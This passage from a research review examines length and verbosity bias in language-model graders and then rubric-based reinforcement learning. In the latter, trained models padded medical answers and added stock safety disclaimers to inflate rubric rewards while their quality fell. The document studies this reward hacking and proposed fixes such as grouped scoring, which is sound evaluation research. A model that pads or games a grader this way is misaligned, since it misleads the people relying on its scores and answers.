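| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

Every grader could tell a complete answer from a truncated one, so none was choosing at random. With the plain prompt, three also tended to prefer padded text. Across the 50 pairs, Llama chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one, or 36 times against 14 if it never declared a tie. Soumik's conclusion that these three favour length regardless of content goes too far, because a grader that ignored content would have scored close to +1.

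The evidence for a preference in the other direction is weak. Claude's −0.12 is a margin of six pairs, and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a margin of two. Margins that small could easily be chance, unless these graders declared a tie on most pairs. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12-pair margin could be chance.

The expansion pairs also have a flaw. In 16 of the 50, the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and scored them by actual length, but a grader that chose the longer text there was choosing the original answer, so its choice does not show a liking for filler. (One of the paper's listed claims, that every grader preferred the shorter answer on these pairs, contradicts its own results.)

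More elaborate prompts mostly strengthened the preference for length. One required step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The other added a rubric of five qualities, including completeness and depth of reasoning, and showed each pair in both orders. The score on expansion pairs rose in eight of the ten combinations of grader and prompt, and the scores of Claude and GPT-4o went from slightly negative to positive. A developer choosing a prompt could easily miss this, because the second prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human choices on the MT-Bench questions from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent.

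Formatting influenced four of the five graders more than length did. Soumik gave them the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. Their preference for markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who judged a sample of 30 pairs preferred markdown 57 per cent of the time, while every grader except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73 per cent of the time. Longer sectioned reports often have more bullet points and subheadings, so an experiment that doesn't hold formatting constant could mistake a preference for markdown for a preference for length.

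### Graders of 2026

Newer graders do better on tests like CALM's. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a margin of five changed verdicts per 100 beyond chance, only one of the seven models had a verbosity bias, and it was one of the two older ones. Ye and colleagues' figures suggest it was GPT-3.5.

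The newer models have not improved on every bias. Averaged over all twelve tests, the median 2026 grader changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, slightly more than GPT-4o's 8.7. Length seems to be one of the easier biases to train away, or at least one that developers have worked on.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports even smaller effects, though it used a different protocol, so its figures are not directly comparable with Soumik's. Among the 21 graders in its bias audit, the largest verbosity bias on MT-Bench questions was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 graders were below 0.005. The graders differed far more in accuracy. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875 for chance-corrected agreement and GPT-4o scored 0.309. Anyone choosing between graders would gain more from checking whether they can recognise a correct answer than from comparing their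 length bias.

These results weaken the claim that current graders have a large, general preference for long text. They are less informative about reports such as A and B. A grader that rejects a long, bad answer may still choose the longer of two equally good ones, and Soumik's test of equally good answers included only the 2025 models.

### Telling the grader to ignore length

Telling the grader to ignore length may not remove the bias. Zheng and colleagues' default prompt for comparisons includes the sentence "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." They probably used that prompt for the repetitive lists, and if so, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 favored the longer lists despite the instruction.

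The rest of the prompt may have undermined the warning about length. The grader must also consider the "depth" and "level of detail" of each answer, and a list of ten items looks more detailed than a list of five. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for grading a single answer keeps the detail criterion but omits the warning. Some of the model's apparent bias may therefore come from following a prompt that favors detail but includes no instruction to disregard repeated detail.

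Graders seem to judge more accurately when they review a verdict they have already given. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compares a standard prompt with three remedies: a prompt that describes the bias, criticism from a separate model trained to detect bias, and self-debiasing, in which the grader criticises its own verdict for that bias and then judges again. Self-debiasing was the most accurate of the three remedies for most combinations of grader and bias. On verbosity, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B from 0.764 to 0.916. It also requires extra work from the grader on every comparison.

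The gain is plausible because some graders can recognise verbosity bias when asked to identify biases. In a separate experiment by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo did so in 90 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all of them.

However, a grader watching for length bias might start to mark down long answers that deserve to win. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found a similar problem with other features of presentation. They told graders to ignore citation formatting, source labels and the way an answer displayed its evidence. The instruction could reduce bias, but it could also make graders worse at distinguishing answers that differed in quality. They argue that researchers should report both effects.

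Developers could take the same precaution with instructions about length by running Soumik's pairs before and after adding the instruction. If the score on the expansion pairs falls towards 0 and the grader still chooses the complete answer on the truncation pairs, the instruction works. If the grader begins to call the complete and truncated answers equal, the instruction has replaced one error with another. None of the prompts and voting schemes that Soumik tried reduced verbosity bias in all the graders. Developers can also correct the grader's scores for length afterwards, though this has its own difficulties.

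### From comparing answers to checking criteria

The experiments support this view only for some graders. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 strongly preferred padded lists, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned clearly towards padded answers. GPT-4o showed little sign of the bias in CALM or under Soumik's plain prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards or against padding depending on the prompt. The size of the bias varies between graders, and its direction may vary too, so developers have to measure it with the grader and prompt they will use.

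Nearly all of this evidence comes from pairwise comparison, whereas a rubric grader usually sees one response at a time. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that research has neglected graders that mark a single answer. Their experiments change the scoring prompt but not the response. When they listed the mark descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, GPT-4o changed its mark on 20 to 24 per cent of responses, depending on the dataset. The average shift was less than a third of a mark. A study of how length affects single marks would need to account for this instability, or it could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of length.

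A length preference found when a grader compares two texts may not carry over when it scores texts one at a time. Saito and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when judging faithfulness and coverage. The preference was strong only when GPT-4 graded each summary by itself, not when it compared two.

A grader's general preference for longer text should affect its scores less when the criteria are yes/no, because padding gains a point only when it changes a verdict. Padding is less likely to change the verdict on "Names the service that failed" than on "Explains the cause thoroughly". So a grader that picks the padded report when comparing two might still give both the same score on a rubric of narrow, factual criteria.

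## The view that longer answers score higher because they say more

A grader that gives no credit for padding can still score longer reports higher, because they may answer more of the question. Suppose a task asks for ten facts, and 200-word reports supply five of them on average while 600-word reports supply seven. A perfect grader would give the short reports an average of 0.50 and the long ones 0.70. Any adjustment that made the averages equal would remove a 0.20 difference that came from including more of the required facts.

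Sharma and colleagues said that longer research reports score higher because they say more, which fits what happens when people ask a model for better work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate versions of 30 legal documents. Their prompts set the level of six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness. Length was not one of the six, yet the excellent versions were the longest on average in every task, and typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones.

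The right length also depends on the question. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) concerns reward models, which score answers during training. It argues that earlier corrections for length made these models less accurate, because people have legitimate reasons to want longer answers to some questions than to others.

A length effect alone is compatible with this view and with its rivals. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 higher and a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions. The comparison controlled for the question, the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position, but not for the answer's content.

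### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, tried to separate length from the things that usually come with it. (They published a later version in 2025 as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*.) They wanted to explain win rates, where a win rate is the share of questions on which a grader prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. They assume that the grader prefers the answer of higher quality, and that the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

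$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the grader will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, but not on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, which normally grows with length. On this account, graders reward length only because longer answers tend to carry more information.

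To estimate information mass, Hu and colleagues calculate an entropy with von Neumann's formula, following earlier work on language models. In that approach, a model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and a matrix records how the lists vary across the text. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation that lies in the $i$-th independent direction, the entropy is

$$-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

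Varied text has high entropy. Repeating a passage adds no new directions, so it should leave the entropy roughly unchanged. The formula does not measure whether a statement is true or whether readers want to know it.

The experiments used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to chatbots. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and graded the results. To vary desirability, Hu and colleagues prompted for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of tangents, and for others that were especially relevant or logical, all about as long as an ordinary answer. The bad answers won far less than half the time and the logical ones won more than half, so GPT-4's grades did not depend on length alone.

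They then varied information mass by asking for either concise or detailed answers, without mentioning any other quality. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones 65.8 per cent of the time, while concise answers did so only 16.0 per cent of the time.

These two results can't show whether the information or the length raised the scores, because both increased together. Hu and colleagues tested length separately by joining three copies of GPT-4's ordinary answer, and the tripled answer lost to the single one more often than it won. That supports their account, at least for this grader. When they used the much smaller Llama3-8B as the grader, the tripled answers had a significantly higher win rate.

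Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer every instruction at five different lengths and compared those answers with its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested length in words | Average length | Entropy per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0 |

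In the last row the entropy is still rising but the win rate has fallen. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of desirability, since very long answers can become less consistent. That may be right, but the experiments don't measure desirability separately from the win rates. This makes the explanation hard to refute, because they can attribute any rise in win rate with length to information mass and any fall to desirability.

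### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which uses the answers in the table as five sets of references. It compares each answer with the reference from the same length band, so a 450-word answer is compared with the one from the 400–600 band. Hu and colleagues also recruited 25 people who work with language models and had five of them judge each batch of about 100 answers. The table gives win rates for GPT-4's answers under three prompts, the last of which asks for both more information and greater desirability.

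| Prompt | Ordinary reference: people | Ordinary reference: GPT-4 | Matched reference: people | Matched reference: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

With matched references, GPT-4 and people agreed to within 1.2 percentage points, both here and in the same test on two other models. With the ordinary references, they differed by 2.3 to 5.4 points. But people chose the concise answer even less often than GPT-4 did. If people's choices are the standard, most of GPT-4's preference against concise answers was justified.

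Detailed answers also keep part of their advantage after matching answers by length. Among human judges, their lead over an even split fell from 11.6 points to 6.0. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made some models' answers longer, but 68 to 84 per cent of the resulting gain in win rate remained when the reference answers matched theirs in length.

AdapAlpaca's results can't show which view is right, though, because matching answers by length removes deserved credit along with undeserved credit. If one model gives a full answer in 700 words and another gives half of it in 150, each is compared with references of similar length, and the scores no longer show which answer a user would prefer. The length bands are also wide enough that a 50-word answer can be compared with a reference three times as long, which may be one reason concise answers still lost most of the time.

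### Whether people share the preference

The comparison with people assumes that people reward length for good reasons, which researchers who study school essays have debated for years. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes two positions. Under the appropriate heuristic assumption, a writer needs some length to develop an argument, so length is a fair sign of quality. Under the judgment bias assumption, length has little to do with quality, and raters are mistaken to reward it. In most of the research the paper reviews, the correlation between length and score is between 0.50 and 0.70.

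Their first study analysed 2,389 English essays by German and Swiss pupils, each marked by trained raters. Measures of the pupils' English and background variables such as gender and country explained 38 per cent of the variation in marks. Adding the word count raised this to 62 per cent. The extra 24 percentage points could be bias, or length could reflect a skill that the other measures missed, such as writing fluently within a 30-minute limit.

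In the second study, 84 trainee teachers marked essays of different lengths to which the trained raters had given the same score. The trainees gave the longer essays lower marks, averaging 2.70 out of 5 compared with 3.11 for the short ones, and the difference was largest among weak essays. The trainees could have been biased against length, or the trained raters could have been too generous to long essays. If the raters were too generous, the short essays were better than long ones with the same score, and the trainees were right to mark them higher.

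Kucia and colleagues compared how closely human marks and those of Llama-3.1-70B, their best grader, followed word counts in three collections of essays.

| Collection | Type of marking | Human raters | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall mark | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | Three traits | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ASAP 2.0, the model's scores followed essay length much less closely than people's did. Noisier marks alone would lower the correlation, but the spread of the scores implies that the model's marks also rose less with length, by about a quarter of a mark per extra 100 words, compared with about half a mark for people's. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model kept more closely to the rubric's criteria on content. The correlations can't establish that, because they don't show what the longer essays contained. On ELLIPSE, the model's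 scores followed length more closely than people's did.

They conclude that the model's errors come mainly from strictness. On ELLIPSE, it marked grammar about one mark lower than people did, on a scale of 1 to 5, and some weaker graders were about 1.5 marks too low on average across the traits. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of questions about computer code, similarly found that model graders were stricter than people on short, medium and long answers alike. Length accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in the gap between the models' marks and people's.

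Strictness can matter to a pupil who needs a pass, but it has less effect on how long and short answers rank, because a grader that takes one mark off every essay leaves their order unchanged. Strictness can therefore be a grader's largest error while length still determines which of two essays ranks higher.

Yang and colleagues have the most direct evidence on expert readers. Practising lawyers compared pairs of the legal documents described above and chose the version written to the higher standard 66.9 per cent of the time. That version was the longer one in 99.3 per cent of pairs, so the choice could reflect either quality or length. Yang and colleagues then took some of these pairs, kept the excellent document, and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was the longer of the two by about the same margin. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. They chose the excellent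 version 43.7 per cent of the time, down from 70.3 per cent before the change.

Yang and colleagues divide the original preference into a part $L$ that goes with length and a remainder $Q$, and assume that the reversal changes only the sign of $L$:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about 66 per cent of the lawyers' original preference above chance was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval of 6 to 57 per cent for the remaining share. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the part associated with length may not be bias. A model that has to write a much longer document may add useful analysis, in which case the lawyers had good reason to change their minds.

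The lawyers' preference was only slightly stronger where the difference in length was larger, which is some evidence against that defence. In the original pairs, they chose the better version 64.0 per cent of the time in the quarter with the smallest differences in length and 65.7 per cent in the quarter with the largest, where the gap was at least 962 words. If they were rewarding additional analysis, I would expect a larger increase. They may have responded to which document was longer and not to how much more it said, although the extra material may also have become less useful as the documents grew.

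The preference nearly disappeared when lawyers scored each document against a rubric. The version written to the higher standard, which was almost always longer, then scored higher only 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Either the longer documents were better and the rubrics failed to capture most of the improvement, or they were mostly just longer and the rubrics were the fairer method.

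### Information that the reader didn't want

Even if graders reward information and not words, some of the credit may be undeserved. An engineer could add the make of the failed disk and its installation date to an incident report. Both facts would be true and new, and would probably raise the entropy, but neither would help anyone repair the checkout. A grader using a criterion such as "Gives detailed evidence" might still reward them. Hu and colleagues give an example of a simple question for which GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer.

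Graders can also prefer wrong information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that compare two answers to a question about an image. In 32 per cent of the pairs in one dataset, the more informative answer was misleading, so the grader had to judge by correctness. The graders' overall accuracy was above 65 per cent, but it fell to slightly better than guessing when such pairs made up half of the data. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the clinical answers that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than the losers, but tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of the rubric.

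The effect of restatement is even harder to reconcile with this view. Answer B, the repetitive report on the full disk, should have about the same information mass as Answer A, so B's extra 0.33 can't be a reward for information.

Human approval does not fully explain the graders' preference for longer answers either. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of graders in several languages, compares their length preference with that of human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models favoured them by about 2 points less. When people called a pair a tie and the grader did not, the grader chose the longer answer 68.7 per cent of the time. Some of those longer answers may have been slightly better in ways that the annotators missed or thought too small to matter, but apart from those cases, no difference in quality justified the choice.

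### Telling deserved credit from undeserved

Soumik tested graders on truncated and padded answers, but not on answers with new but unwanted facts. If the task also asked how many orders the shop had lost, an experiment could cover all the cases by adding the same number of words to Answer A in four ways.

| Words added to Answer A | What a higher score would be |
|---|---|
| The number of lost orders | Deserved credit, up to the weight of that criterion |
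| The make and age of the disk | Credit for information that the task didn't ask for |
| The cause, stated again | Repetition credit |
| Linking phrases and courtesies | Length bias without repetition |

Someone would have to decide what the task requires before seeing the answers, or the grader's own taste for detail could influence the standard. It would be better to give the reports to engineers and measure how often and how quickly they repair the fault than to rely on readers' preferences, because readers may share the grader's bias.

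Yang and colleagues' lawyers could partly settle the question with the documents they already have. A separate group could list the correct and relevant legal points in each weaker document before and after the model lengthened it. If the longer versions contain more of these points, the lawyers' change of preference was at least partly justified. If they contain no more and are no better argued, the change was due to length bias.

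## The view that the rubric is at fault: what it asks for and how it adds up

The remaining explanation is that the rubric is at fault, either because it omits something readers care about or because it combines the verdicts badly. Such faults are easiest to see when developers use the score as a training reward, because the model then has thousands of chances to find easy ways to raise it. In two 2026 studies, models trained on rubrics from the same collection gave far longer medical answers. These answers scored higher on the rubric, but graders without a rubric mostly judged them worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes it to the weighted sum used to combine the verdicts.

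### Rubrics that mostly ask for more

Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward for each answer was its weighted rubric score.

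In each subject, the researchers did one training run with a strong grader and one with a weak grader. They chose the graders by comparing candidates with a reference panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science. On a separate set of answers, the panel's members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other.

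The case against the rubric rests mainly on the medical run with the strong grader. A panel of graders compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. Mistakes by the training grader can't explain the preference for the trained model, because the panel was applying the rubric itself.

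The rubric-free graders also rated both models on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Over the same run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

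To explain the pattern, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the grader has to check. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6 per cent, with the rest unclassified. Almost half the weight went to specific assertions, such as the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Training raised the share of presence-based criteria that the trained model met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its share for absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, many of which a model can meet by adding a stock sentence. An extra sentence may well earn credit under such a rubric and will rarely lose any.

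The imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might ramble or mislead.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on length is correlational. They followed the same prompts through eight stages of training and found that answers meeting more presence-based criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53), while absence-based criteria showed no such relationship. Those answers also made more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was no higher, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. A long answer will therefore tend to get a lower mark than a short one, even if each of its claims is just as likely to be true.

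The rubric-free prompt favours the untrained model in a second way. It includes the instruction that a response listing many items and getting several wrong "should score lower than a shorter response that is fully accurate". The instruction is sensible, but it means that 78.4 per cent is not a neutral measure of what readers would choose. Even so, three leading graders mostly chose the shorter answers, which would be unlikely if they strongly preferred length.

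When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They say the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence-based criteria carry 76.1 per cent of the weight. But that balance can't explain the smaller fall in the rubric-free ratings, because the model had trained on RubricHub's criteria in both cases and these graders saw no rubric. The difference more likely comes from the questions.

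### What a weak grader adds

The runs with GPT-4o-mini show how much a poor grader adds to the harm done by a poor rubric. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training grader were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science.

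The grader's mistakes were of three kinds, in similar proportions. Sometimes it gave full credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, sometimes it credited a claim that the answer only implied, and sometimes it accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific point. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in much the same proportions, but about a seventh as many.

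The weak grader also led to longer answers. In medicine they grew to 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under the strong grader. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality, made without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. The strong grader therefore avoided more than half of the decline in medicine, but a substantial part remained.

Small graders can also give credit for a criterion when the response contains nothing that it requires. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) used GPT-5.5 to delete the information or action that one criterion demanded from each of 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic remarks, these rates were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent, so the graders did sometimes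 detect the missing content. The rubric is therefore not the only source of error when developers train with graders like these.

### How a sum lets easy criteria replace a hard one

Suppose a rubric for incident reports has ten criteria of equal weight. Four concern the diagnosis: the failed service, the evidence, the cause and the fix. The other six ask for background, such as the server's age and its last maintenance date. Report C meets all four diagnostic criteria and one background criterion, and scores 0.50. Report D omits the cause but meets the other three diagnostic criteria and five background criteria, and scores 0.80, even though an engineer with a broken checkout would rather have Report C.

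*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that training makes this problem worse. Each criterion in a sum adds a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs an ambulance takes clinical reasoning that a small model can't reliably do. A reminder to drink plenty of water can add as many points and takes almost no skill. Training to raise expected reward therefore gives a model no incentive to improve at the harder task when it can collect many points from easy ones.

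The paper's alternative, ProRubric, is a form of conjunctive aggregation. Before training, a language model divides each checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a clinical protocol. For a patient with a new complaint, these are ruling out dangerous causes, choosing examinations and tests, and deciding where the patient should go next. A group earns either its full weight or nothing. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ (by including what it asks for, or by avoiding the fault it describes) and 0 if not. Let $W_k$ be the sum of the absolute weights of the criteria in group $G_k$. The score is

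$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

If the four diagnostic criteria form one group and the six background criteria another, Report C scores 0.40 and Report D scores 0.

Grouping also changes how much each improvement raises the score. Suppose a group has three criteria of equal weight, and the model independently meets two easy ones 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 20 per cent of the time. Under a sum, a gain of ten percentage points on any criterion raises the expected score by the same amount. Under grouping, the increase is proportional to the probability that the other two criteria are met. That probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for either easy one, so the same gain on the hard criterion raises the expected score 4.5 times as much.

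Grouping alone doesn't discourage padding or needless tests if no criterion mentions them. Each ProRubric group therefore ends with a failure clause, which names a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. In one example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric turns the original rubric's 32 criteria into four groups. The first, on recognising an emergency, fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. A model can't make up for that mistake with points from elsewhere in the group, as it could if the criteria were simply summed. It can still make up for a failed group with points from other groups, because the program adds the groups' scores.

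Other researchers have changed the sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the sum but sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of how the criteria depend on one another. A report that names the wrong cause could then earn less for recommending a fix, since it would fix the wrong fault. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence when a grader returns scores between 0 and 1. If the grader gives 0.9 for "met" and 0.1 for "not met" on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first criterion affects the total four times as much.

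Grouping criteria can lower a concise sectioned report's score further. Answer A, which stated the cause of the checkout failure once, scored 0.67 under the six-criterion rubric because its Summary and Recommendation did not repeat the cause. If a developer groups those criteria by section and gives credit only when every criterion in a section is met, Answer A loses all credit for those two sections and scores 0.33. Answer B, which repeats the cause, still scores 1.00, so the gap doubles from 0.33 to 0.67. If the developer marks "Summary states the cause" as essential, so that failing it sets the reward to zero, Answer A gets no reward. Developers who want to use conjunctive aggregation should merge duplicate criteria first.

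### Training on the sum and on the groups

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on RubricHub's medical questions, with Doubao-mini as the training grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the results on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

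After the smaller model was trained on the weighted sum, its coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. One of those criteria is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

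With ProRubric, the same model scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. It met both criteria for the baby with a fever, in 5,277 characters. ProRubric recovered 38 per cent of the appropriateness lost by training on the sum, but the model still scored 17.3 points lower than before any training. The larger model followed the same pattern, scoring 29.5 when trained on the sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

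The measured loss depends heavily on the grader. Appropriateness fell by 8.2 points under the sum when graded by Doubao-lite, a relative of the training grader, and by 28.1 when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians slightly less than they agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). A third grader, GPT-5.6-luna, gave every model much lower marks but ranked them in nearly the same order.

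### Testing the reward before training

If summing rubric scores rewards easy additions to an answer, the effect should appear before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
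| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the criterion scores are summed, a model that deletes the key advice and names one more checklist item scores about six points higher. Grouping the same criteria removes the reward for naming the item, and ProRubric also penalises the needless test.

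The table gives much less support to the claim that grouping protects the key decision. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 0.8 points when the researchers grouped the original criteria, no more than when they summed them, and by only 2.2 points under ProRubric. The untrained model's answers may already have failed most groups, leaving little credit to lose. Or the training grader may have missed the deletion, as Fan and Yoon's graders usually did. The paraphrase test shows that rewording makes little difference to the reward, but it can't detect a grader that consistently gives credit for missing content.

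### Changing the length and the other controls

To find out what caused the fall in appropriateness, the researchers retrained the 4B model with one part of the procedure changed at a time. They ran each version three times.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
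| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

The control most relevant to concise answers is the length-matched one, in which the limit was halved. Answers became 42 per cent shorter, but appropriateness rose by only 1.1 points, so shortening a padded answer isn't enough to make it good. ProRubric's answers were longer than these and scored almost ten points higher, so total length can't be the only thing that matters.

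But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the control doesn't show what would happen at the original length. The runs with a penalty for drifting from the untrained model come closer. With the heaviest penalty, the model trained on the sum wrote 4,100 characters on average and scored 49.3 for appropriateness. The paper attributes this recovery to the model having nearly stopped learning, and the model's coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's. Since the penalty limits both length and learning, these runs can't separate their effects. With a lighter penalty, the model trained on the sum scored 27.9 for appropriateness and wrote 12,300 characters, while the model trained with ProRubric scored 48.0 and wrote 4,900 characters, with higher coverage. That is the largest difference between the two rewards at any setting.

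New weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave negative weights to criteria that asked for needless tests. Duplicates made up 11.3 per cent of the list, which suggests how common they are in rubrics written by a language model. Removing them didn't restore appropriateness, though duplicates could still affect which of two particular answers scores higher.

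The results also show that all-or-nothing scoring isn't essential. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, and a grader that read the original checklist and gave one overall score from 1 to 10 did as well as ProRubric. The paper concludes that the harm comes from scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. It doesn't claim that all-or-nothing scoring is better.

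### Science and writing

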